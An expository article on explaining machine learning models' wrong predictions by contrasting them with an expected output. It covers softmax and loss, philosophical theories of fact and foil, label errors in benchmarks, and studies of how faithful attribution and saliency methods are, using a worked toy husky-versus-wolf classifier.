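# Explaining a model's wrong predictions by comparing them with the expected output

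## Wrong predictions, expected outputs and explanations

In machine learning, a wrong prediction is an output that differs from the expected output, the one the model should have given. For example, an image classifier might label a dog as a wolf, or a chatbot might get a person's birthday wrong. Someone who knows the expected output can ask why the model gave a different output instead, which is a narrower question than why it gave that output. Researchers have developed techniques that use the expected output to trace an error to parts of the input, training examples, values inside the model or a step in a long answer. These techniques all use a few quantities that classifiers and language models compute.

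### From an input to a prediction

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier usually has two parts, which Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) write in symbols in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. An encoder, which can have any number of layers, turns the input x into a list of numbers h. A final layer then uses a table of weights W, with one row for each class, to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. It multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in the class's row and adds the products. Many models also add a constant, the bias, as Bunescu (2024) does in *Softmax regression*. The class with the highest logit is the prediction.

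An invented classifier, small enough to check by hand, will serve as the running example. It receives a photograph of a husky and has to choose between "wolf", "husky" and "cat". It has no encoder and no bias. Its input is three features (snow, pointed ears, a collar), and each has the value 1 because the photograph shows all three. These are its weights:

| Class | Snow | Pointed ears | Collar | Logit |
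| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf | 2.0 | 1.5 | -0.5 | 3.0 |
| Husky | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cat | -1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Since every feature equals 1, each logit is the sum of its row. "Wolf" has the highest logit, 0.5 above "husky", so the model incorrectly outputs "wolf".

Logits can be any size and can be negative. The model turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Here the three powers are about 20.09, 12.18 and 1.65, and they add up to 33.92. The probabilities are therefore about 0.59 for wolf, 0.36 for husky and 0.05 for cat. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the prediction stays the same. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, each one depends on all the logits. The probability of "wolf" can therefore rise because the logit for "husky"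 fell, even if the logit for "wolf" didn't change.

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier like this one, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expected output. With "husky" as the expected output, the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If the model gave "husky" a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. With the same three probabilities, the loss would be about 3.02 if the expected output were "cat" and about 0.52 if it were "wolf", the model's actual prediction. Even a correct prediction therefore usually has a loss above 0. Computing the loss requires an expected output, whereas computing the logits and probabilities requires only the input and the weights.

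### The same steps in a language model

A language model runs this procedure once for every token (a word or a piece of one), with the entries of its vocabulary as the classes. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text as input. An answer of fifty tokens therefore takes fifty classifications, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

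A model's errors can depend on how the system picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would follow the prefix about a third of the time even though "all" scores higher. Sampling with a low temperature falls between these methods. The system divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, and Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, while 0.1 raises it to 0.95. They report that sampling is the usual method in practice because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A language model can therefore give a wrong answer even when the right one was more probable. The model's scores can't explain such a draw, so it's worth running the prompt several times before looking for a deeper cause.

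Training uses the same loss as before, with the next token in the training text as the expected output. If the text continues with "all", the loss at that position is about 0.81. When the writer of the text made a mistake, training lowers the loss by making that mistake more probable.

### What makes a prediction wrong

A prediction is wrong when it doesn't match the expected output, which comes from a source outside the model, such as a dataset label, a specification, a person's correction or a person's expectation. In contrastive explanation, the wrong output is called the "fact" and the expected output is called the "foil".

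Alan Turing drew a related distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An "error of conclusion" can arise only once people attach a meaning to the machine's signals, such as when the machine types a false sentence in English. The husky classifier made an error of conclusion, because its arithmetic is correct.

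Now suppose that a biologist photographs a wolf in the snow, and the wolf wears a radio collar. The classifier receives the same three feature values, so it computes the same logits and probabilities and again outputs "wolf", which is now correct. The calculation is identical in both cases, so any explanation based on it alone must be too. Such an explanation can show why the model output "wolf", but explaining why the model was *wrong* also requires the expected output.

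Errors can still leave a trace inside larger models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a language model's internal activations carry some signal about whether its answer is accurate. But this signal is a statistical regularity over many answers, and someone had to compare those answers with the truth to discover it.

Kalai and colleagues argue mainly that ordinary training produces errors even when the training text contains none. They divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, then build a classifier that labels an output valid if the language model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's misclassification rate, minus correction terms that are small when few of the possible answers are valid and the model is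 well calibrated. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the classifier can't do well, so the model can't either. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

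The theorem is about rates, so it can't explain why a model produced a particular false date. It should still limit what people expect from a diagnosis. Some wrong predictions have an identifiable cause, such as a misleading feature or a mislabelled training example. For others, the only finding may be that the training data contained too little information to determine the answer.

### What a person diagnosing an error may want

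People who ask why the classifier output "wolf" may want different things. One person wants to know whether the animal or the background in the photograph drove the answer. Another wants to trace the error to the training pictures that taught the model to weigh snow so heavily or, in a deep network, to the internal parts that carried the snow's influence to the output. A third wants a change that would correct the result. This could be a change to the photograph, the weights or the training set, but changing the photograph would not correct the model's prediction for the next husky in the snow.

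Attribution is the main tool for answering the questions about the input and the origin. It scores how much each of several things contributed to a chosen quantity. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by what receives the scores. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a token. Data attribution scores each training example for its influence on the output, and component attribution scores internal parts of the model, such as neurons or layers. The paper argues that these three fields, which developed in separate research communities, rely on the same few techniques. Researchers remove or alter something and observe the output, use gradients to estimate the effect of small changes, or fit a simple linear model to the complicated one.

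The scores depend on choices that a coloured heat-map doesn't show. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that split one prediction into contributions from its features. These methods usually split the logit of a single class. They also need a reference input, such as an all-black image or the average of the data. If f(x) is the logit for the real input and f(x′) the logit for the reference, most of these methods divide up the difference f(x) − f(x′). Changing the reference changes this difference, and often the scores. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical feature rankings.

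Explaining a wrong prediction also involves choosing whether and how to include the expected output in the quantity being explained. That quantity could be the logit for the predicted "wolf", the logit for the expected "husky", the gap between them or the loss on "husky", and explaining each one answers a different question about the same photograph.

An attribution also doesn't necessarily show how to correct an error. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature from outside. Most attribution methods measure an association relative to the reference, and drawing a causal claim from that association requires assumptions that studies rarely state. A high score for snow is therefore a reason to test whether the output changes when the snow is removed from the photograph.

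### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The paper illustrates how much the two can differ with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached any of its answers.

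This distinction matters most for wrong predictions. People who know the expected output often have a theory of the mistake before they see any explanation, and they easily accept an explanation that fits it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should be able to explain incorrect predictions "just the same as correct ones", and that tests of faithfulness should therefore not rely on gold labels, the answers recorded as correct in a dataset. An explanation can match what the model should have done while misdescribing what it did. Their rule still allows researchers to explain an error by comparing it with the right answer. Researchers can use the label to choose which of the model's scores to examine, as long as they don't also use it to judge the explanation of that score.

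Testing whether an explanation is faithful is hard because we usually have no independent record of how the model reached its output. In one common test, erasure, researchers delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Another test is to explain a model that is simple enough to read directly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this for LIME, their method for explaining any classifier with a simple model fitted around one input. They trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered over 90% of the features those classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to small models, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to large ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open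 problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which task and for which inputs.

Asking a language model to explain its own mistake runs into the same problem, because the explanation is also generated text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that such self-explanations favour plausibility, and conjectures that training on human preferences may be part of the reason.

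The husky and wolf example comes from another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who knew the cause of the error in advance. They trained a classifier on only 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Every student saw the explanations on a second look, and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from looking twice. The students' answer can be marked correct only because the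 researchers had chosen the training photographs to make the classifier rely on snow. Without that setup, the same explanation would be just as convincing, but researchers would still have to test it.

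## Which expected output to compare with

People who ask why a classifier labeled a photograph of a husky "wolf" usually want to know why it chose "wolf" rather than "husky". They might instead be asking why it chose "wolf" rather than "cat", which has a different answer. Anyone explaining an error therefore has to choose which output to compare the wrong one with. Philosophers developed most of the theory behind this choice between 1980 and 1990, long before researchers applied it to neural networks.

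### Facts and foils

The book chapter *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) uses the story of Adam and the apple to show how changing the foil changes the explanation of the same event. "Because he was hungry" can explain why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than a pear, which would have fed him just as well. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds the question of why Adam, rather than Satan, ate the apple, which has to be answered with some difference between the two.

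In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the Difference Condition, a rule for explaining why P happened rather than Q. One must cite a cause of P and show that nothing corresponding to it happened in the case of Q. If Eve handed Adam an apple and nobody handed him a pear, that difference explains why he ate the apple rather than a pear. His hunger doesn't explain it, because it would have led him to eat either fruit. Miller (2021) builds a formal model on this condition in *Contrastive explanation*.

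Another philosopher, Temple, had objected in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions need no theory of their own. Lipton replied that answering the second question requires explaining P and separately explaining why Q didn't happen, whereas someone asking the first wants only the difference between P and Q.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Its first major finding is that people want to know why an event happened instead of a particular alternative, called the foil. They also expect one or two causes selected from many, and a cause satisfies them more than a probability does. By that standard, "the model gave 'wolf' a probability of 0.59" is accurate but a poor explanation. Since this literature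 is about everyday explanations between people, it is better evidence of what users will ask than of what will help an engineer repair a model.

People often leave the foil unstated, which can cause misunderstandings. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Explanation software that has to guess the foil can make the same mistake.

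### Hypothetical foils and real second cases

Miller's formal version uses structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others. One can change a variable in such a model and recalculate the rest. Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A "rather than" question compares what happened with a hypothetical alternative, as in "Why did the classifier output 'wolf' rather than 'husky' for this photograph?" The answer gives the cause of "wolf" and the missing cause of "husky". A "but" question compares two things that both happened, as in "Why did it output 'wolf' for this photograph but 'husky' for that one?"

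Suppose the second photograph shows the same husky on grass, with its ears and collar visible. Without the snow, the logits are 1.0 for "wolf", 2.0 for "husky" and 1.5 for "cat", so the classifier correctly outputs "husky". Snow is the only difference between the inputs, so it explains why the outputs differ. Real photographs differ in many ways at once, so a second photograph isn't much use unless it closely resembles the first.

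Some clinicians who used an AI diagnosis system in intensive care wanted this kind of comparison. They asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis, according to a 2019 study that Miller cites. In 2021, Miller knew of no explanation method for such questions. *A Logic-based Framework for Contrastive Explanations* (Jaakkola, 2025) has since defined one in formal logic, using the example of why one flower is a Setosa while another is a Versicolor.

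The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber had already divided explanatory questions in a similar way in 2002. In the table, the "object" is a photograph and the "property" is the output it receives.

| Type | General form | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why does this photograph get "wolf"? |
| P-contrast | Why does a have P, rather than Q? | Why does it get "wolf" rather than "husky"? |
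| O-contrast | Why does a have P, while object b has Q? | Why does it get "wolf" while that one gets "husky"? |
| T-contrast | Why does a have P at one time, but Q at another? | Why does it get "wolf" now when it got "husky" before last week's update? |

Error diagnosis usually starts from a P-contrast between an actual property P, the output the photograph received, and an ideal property Q, the output it should have received. An ordinary P-contrast, such as "wolf" rather than "cat", needs only two possible outputs. A contrast with an ideal also needs a reason to call Q correct. O-contrasts and T-contrasts have the practical advantage that the model produced the expected output in the other case, so we know it can.

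### What drops out of the comparison

A common argument for naming a foil is that it makes explaining easier, because the explanation can leave out any cause that the fact and the foil share. Miller gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. Someone who asks why the program didn't choose "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird. Crows and magpies both have beaks, feathers, wings and feet, so the explanation can skip these and mention the magpie's white colouring.

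The same thing happens in the running example. Pointed ears add 1.5 to both the "wolf" logit and the "husky" logit. Subtracting the husky row of weights from the wolf row leaves 1.5 for snow, 0 for ears and -1.0 for the collar, which add up to the gap of 0.5. The explanation no longer includes the ears, although they make the second-largest contribution to the "wolf" logit. With "cat" as the foil, the differences are 3.0, 0.5 and -1.0, so all three features remain. A foil therefore shortens an explanation only if it has a lot in common with the fact.

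The saving is also mostly for the reader, because software has to examine both outputs before it can find what they share. *Why this and not that?* (2025) makes this part of its definitions, which require one formula that answers "Why P?" and another, with a similar structure, that answers "Why not Q?"

Sometimes, though, a shared cause is the real fault. Miller retells a philosopher's example of a barn that burned down after someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen, dry hay and the lack of sprinklers were also causes, but a comparison with barns that didn't burn leaves them out because most of those barns share them. That is fine for oxygen, but an insurer might reasonably decide that every barn needs sprinklers, and the comparison would hide that need. An O-contrast would also hide a bug that badly crops every photograph.

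The zero for ears in the running example means that ears didn't favour "wolf" over "husky", but it could hide a fault too. If the two animals' ears look different, a good model should use that difference. With an ear weight of 2.5 for "husky" instead of 1.5, this classifier would have given the right answer. The comparison shows what separated the two outputs, so it can't reveal a feature that *should* have separated them but didn't. When the same error recurs on many inputs, the causes that dropped out are worth rechecking.

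### Where the expected output comes from

The gold label is the easiest expected output to obtain, since a labelled dataset has one for every example. It records an annotator's decision, which may have been careless or made for a different purpose.

Finding the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit, requires no label. In the running example, the runner-up is "husky", the right answer. But it is also "husky" when the classifier correctly outputs "wolf" for the biologist's photograph of a wolf with a radio collar. Comparing with the runner-up shows what decided between the model's top two classes, but it helps to explain an error only if the runner-up is the correct class.

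The user may expect yet another output. MYCIN, an early expert system, let users ask "Why didn't you do X?", where X was what they had expected. Miller values such questions because the expected answer shows what the person doesn't understand. If the expectation is wrong, a good explanation shows why that answer doesn't fit.

For generated text, the expected output might be a corrected version of that text. An editor who fixes a false date will often also improve the wording, so comparing whole paragraphs would mix the error with stylistic preferences. It is better to keep only the smallest change that removes the error. One still has to choose the token at which to compare.

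Programmers often judge code by running tests, which don't specify which program the model should have written, since many programs could pass. "Why did the model write this rather than code that passes?" therefore has no definite answer until someone picks a passing program. A human's solution might differ from the model's code in dozens of lines, while the smallest repair of the model's code might change only one. The repair is usually the better comparison because it differs from the model's code in little besides the error.

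### When there isn't exactly one right answer

A photograph may show both a husky and a cat, and most questions have a correct answer that can be phrased in many ways. Comparing the error with only one correct output can be misleading. Suppose a language model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and two correct phrasings 0.35 and 0.25. Greedy decoding would choose the wrong answer because it is more probable than either correct phrasing. But the correct phrasings have a total probability of 0.60, so the error comes from the split between them, and teaching the model the fact again may not be the best remedy.

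The theory allows for this, because a foil can be a set of outputs. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen compared P with a class of alternatives. The documentation of a software package, *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)*, gives an example in which the fact is a predicted student grade of 6.5 and the foil is any higher grade.

Other tasks have no definite set of right answers. People can agree that a summary is bad without agreeing on what a good one would look like. The foil then has to be a property that an output could have, rather than a specific output. For example, to explain why a summary left out the date, one can compare it with summaries that include the date, whatever else they contain. If people disagree even about whether the date belongs there, one can explain the output relative to each person's view, but calling it an error assumes that one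 of those views is right.

Sometimes the model could never have produced the expected output. If the dog in the photograph is an Alaskan malamute, the running example's classifier can't output "malamute" because that isn't one of its three classes. This fully explains why it didn't, and studying the snow adds nothing. Such cases are harder to notice in language models, which can assign some probability to almost any text. If the training data never mentioned a person's birthday, one could still compare the model's false date with the true one and get a score for every word of the prompt, but the scores wouldn't show that the model lacked the information. It helps to first run the prompt many times and check whether the expected output ever appears.

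### When the reference is wrong

A prediction can also look wrong because the gold label is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a case in which the gold label looks doubtful. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how often labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. For two very large datasets, they showed the workers only a sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were errors. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or about 6%.

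The workers agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 of those 2,916 photographs. They judged both the original and suggested labels right for 597 and neither right for 293, and they reached no majority for the other 598. About half of the photographs therefore had no single correction that could serve as a foil.

The workers saw only flagged photographs. When experts checked a sample of the unflagged ones, they found problems with 16% of the labels, and Northcutt and colleagues estimate that closer to 20% of the ImageNet labels are wrong. That figure depends heavily on what counts as wrong, because in more than half of the problems the experts found, the original label was correct but so was another one.

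Even a low rate of label errors matters a great deal when studying only wrong predictions. A test set of 1,000 photographs might have wrong labels on 3% of them. A model that names the true class 95% of the time, whether or not the label is right, would mistakenly disagree with about 49 correct labels and rightly disagree with about 28 wrong ones. More than a third of its apparent errors would then be label errors. For a model that names the true class 99% of the time, the share would be about three quarters.

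Real models probably do worse than this on mislabelled examples, because they can learn the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, which is much smaller, went from last to first. So a model can also be wrong when it matches the gold label, and nobody will think to ask for an explanation in that case.

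OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model changes code to solve a described software problem and hidden tests check the result. Experienced engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI selected tasks that were difficult for o3. But these are the failures that someone would want to explain, and in most of them the task itself was at fault.

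In one of these tasks, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. A program that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. The model can't deduce the expected output from the description, so an explanation of why it chose a different name would only explain a guess. Some models pass such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI treated as a sign that the model had seen information about the solutions in training.

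OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too lax and let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the issue human reviewers chose most often. Tests can therefore accept incomplete fixes as well as reject correct ones.

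Even mathematics problems with definite answers can contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, originally reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* then pointed out that the first public example contained a meaningless formula, and the problem's author agreed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42% (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). The reviews may have defined errors differently, but the rise from about 5% to 42% suggests that even expert checking can miss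 most of the faults in a reference. Before explaining a wrong prediction, it makes sense to check the expected output by having someone work out the answer without seeing the gold label.

### What a reader learns from the comparison

According to the essay *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022), such an explanation should give an actual condition and an alternative condition that would have led to the alternative outcome. For example, a friend bought a house because she had the money and thought it a good investment, and if she had been poor, she wouldn't have bought it. For the husky, the actual condition is snow and the alternative is no snow, in which case the classifier outputs "husky". This is definite information about the model, but only about these two outputs, and it gives no reason to think that the foil is correct.

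Suppose an annotator mistakenly labels the biologist's wolf "husky". Comparing the outputs gives the same faithful explanation as for the real husky, but this time the model's prediction was correct. An engineer who trusted the label and trained the model on it would train the model to misclassify the wolf, even though every number in the explanation was correct.

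## What ordinary explanations show when the prediction is wrong

An explanation method follows the same steps whether the prediction is right or wrong, which is why the husky and the biologist's wolf get the same explanation. Explanations of errors can still differ from explanations of correct predictions, for reasons outside the method. When the prediction is wrong, the method can be used to explain either the predicted output or the expected one. Models also tend to be less confident when they are wrong, which affects some of the scores, and readers who know the answer is wrong judge the explanation differently.

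*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines faithfulness without using the true label. Its consistency criterion is that inputs with the same explanation should get the same prediction. Its sufficiency criterion is that if an explanation cites a property of the input, other inputs with that property should get the same prediction too. If a classifier labels every picture of a zebra "savannah", then the explanation "it contains a zebra" is fully sufficient, even for a picture taken in a city zoo, where the label is wrong. The result depends on which inputs one tests, though. Models make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, so an explanation method could be less faithful on errors as a group without treating any single error differently.

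### Explaining one output at a time

Most attribution methods divide up the score of one output and name no foil, which is known as single-output attribution. In the running example, each feature's contribution to a logit is its value times its weight, if the reference input has every feature at 0. Here are the contributions for the predicted class and the expected one:

| Output explained | Snow | Pointed ears | Collar | Logit |
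| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf | 2.0 | 1.5 | -0.5 | 3.0 |
| Husky | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The ears add the same amount to the "wolf" and "husky" logits, and without them the classifier would still output "wolf", by 1.5 to 1.0. Someone who saw only the "wolf" row might wrongly conclude that the ears, as well as the snow, misled the classifier. Snow also contributes positively to both logits, so one has to compare the sizes of the contributions, which attribution of the logit difference does.

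Explaining the probability of "wolf" instead of its logit gives a different result. One simple method multiplies each feature's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that feature. For the probability of "wolf", this gives 0.41 for snow, 0.01 for ears and -0.24 for the collar. The value for ears is close to zero because increasing that feature would raise the "husky" logit just as much as the "wolf" logit. Software that explains probabilities therefore already compares the prediction with the other classes, although it combines "husky" and "cat" in one comparison.

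With real images, people can find it hard to tell which class an explanation is for. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) tested nine methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter for an output. Participants saw an animal photograph with maps for the classifier's four highest-scoring classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. They were right 43.9% of the time with the best method, Grad-CAM, and 22.2% with the worst, integrated gradients. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

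### Appropriate and inappropriate evidence

A classifier can be right or wrong, and the evidence it used can be appropriate or inappropriate for the task. This gives four combinations:

| | Appropriate evidence | Inappropriate evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right prediction | A magpie labelled "magpie" because of its white feathers | The biologist's wolf labelled "wolf" because of the snow |
| Wrong prediction | A pot pie decorated with lemons labelled "lemon" because of the lemons | The husky labelled "wolf" because of the snow |

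The pie is a real error from *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), and the lemons presumably caused it. If so, the classifier recognised something that was in the picture. Training it to ignore lemons would be a poor remedy, and the dataset's rule for labelling pictures that show two things may deserve more attention.

The wolf and husky predictions need the same remedy, even though the wolf prediction is correct. Anyone who looks for bad evidence only among the errors will miss it in the wolf prediction. Whether snow is bad evidence also depends on the task, since it might be a reasonable clue in a nature reserve without dogs.

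### When appearances mislead

The table describes the evidence that a classifier used, but an explanation may show something else. A map that highlights the ground under a husky looks odd because people don't identify dogs that way, but it is faithful if the classifier relied on the snow. In that case, a map that traces the dog's head would be unfaithful, even though it would look more sensible.

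Some methods tend to produce sensible-looking maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some existing methods produced maps that did not depend on the model or its training data. They compared these methods to edge detection, which finds outlines in an image without a trained model. An outline of the husky would suggest that the classifier had used the dog, but such a method would produce the same outline for a classifier that used only the snow.

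*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested attribution maps on classifiers with a known source of evidence. Researchers trained 100 classifiers, each on a pair of similar species. They assigned the labels at random, then altered the images in one of the two classes, so that only the alteration could predict the label. In 70% of the runs, the classifier's test accuracy was above 95%, which it could hardly have reached without using the alteration. The maps detected some alterations better than others, and were potentially misleading when a classifier had chosen a class because the alteration was *absent*.

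A missing feature can matter in the running example too. Suppose the husky has no collar. The logits become 3.5 for "wolf" and 2.0 for "husky", and the collar contributes 0 to both. An attribution chart would make the collar look irrelevant, even though adding one would narrow the gap from 1.5 to 0.5. Wrong labels in the training data can be just as hard to see. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that attribution maps looked similar whether a model had learned the right or the wrong label for an image.

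Explanations can make an error look less wrong. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), a study of 165 people, explanations that showed examples led people to rate a digit classifier's mistakes as more correct. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* found a similar but small effect from highlighting features in the examples. Misclassified images had an average correctness rating of 1.93 with highlighting and 1.77 for equivalent items without it, and the effect appeared only for certain images.

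All this assumes that readers can recognise an error. Someone who doesn't know the expected output may never ask why the model didn't produce it. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), participants identified 77% of a classifier's mistakes on familiar digits, but only 43% on digits in Kannada, a script they didn't know.

### Tests on real mistakes

Samuel and colleagues also ran an early experiment on errors, in which they showed participants misclassified animal photographs, each with one saliency map for the predicted class and one for the true class. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the maps justified the mistake. Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 respondents, who knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

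The average ratings for the nine methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38, where 3 means "neither agree nor disagree". The standard deviations were all above 1, so the ranking of the methods is not very informative. The experiment measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, although Samuel and colleagues call it a test of reliability. It also had no correctly classified images for comparison.

A newer test uses text instead of maps. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduces FaithTrace, which explains an image classifier's prediction with short phrases. Two other models first produce 130 candidate phrases for the predicted class. For each phrase, FaithTrace then uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, to find the direction in which the classifier's internal features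 would have to move to resemble that phrase.

If z is the list of features, v is that direction (scaled to length 1) and g(z) is the logit of the predicted class, the phrase's directional score is the limit of

[g(z + δv) − g(z)] / δ

as δ shrinks to 0. A positive score means that moving slightly towards the phrase raises the logit. FaithTrace outputs the phrases with the highest scores.

The researchers tried this on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers, using the top three phrases for each image. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, FaithTrace's phrases averaged a score of 0.069, compared with 0.035 for the better of two earlier methods and -0.027 for randomly chosen phrases. On each of the five classifiers, at most 2% of FaithTrace's phrases scored below zero. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because FaithTrace chooses its phrases by maximising the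 same score. The researchers didn't test whether the phrases help people.

In one example, a classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron". FaithTrace's top phrase was "wetland habitat", while the earlier methods produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background misled the classifier. They may well be right, but the score shows only that moving towards "wetland habitat" would raise the heron logit, not that the background in this photograph outweighed the evidence for "jay". The candidate phrases also came from prompts about herons, so the explanation couldn't cover what the classifier had missed about the jay. Replacing the background and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

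### Confidence and the size of an explanation

The same study shows how easily confidence can distort a comparison between right and wrong predictions. In a second test, the researchers moved the features by larger amounts and recorded the change in a confidence score. To compute this score, they subtracted the highest other logit from the predicted class's logit, then used an S-shaped function to convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

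Moving ResNet-50's features away from FaithTrace's phrases lowered the score by a total of 0.048, averaged over 1,000 general test images, and by 0.173 on the misclassified ones. This larger drop does not by itself show that the explanations are more faithful when the classifier is wrong, because the effect of moving away from random phrases also grew, from 0.009 to 0.043. Both effects probably grew because the S-shaped function that converts the margin into the score is steepest when the margin is small. Raising the margin from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the score by about 0.023, while raising it from 5.0 to 5.1 adds only about 0.0006.

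Confidence may also account for much of the clearest measured difference between explanations of right and wrong predictions, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They define an explanation as a set of pixels such that, as long as those pixels stay the same, no small change to the others can alter the predicted class. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any pixel from it would break this guarantee. Software for verifying neural networks proves that both conditions hold.

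Wu and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 5%. They collected 300 correctly classified images and 300 incorrectly classified ones, and excluded from the averages any image whose prediction these changes could not alter. The explanations contained 177 pixels on average for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. Explanations for a second network, trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs, were smaller, averaging 128 pixels for correct predictions and 311 for incorrect ones.

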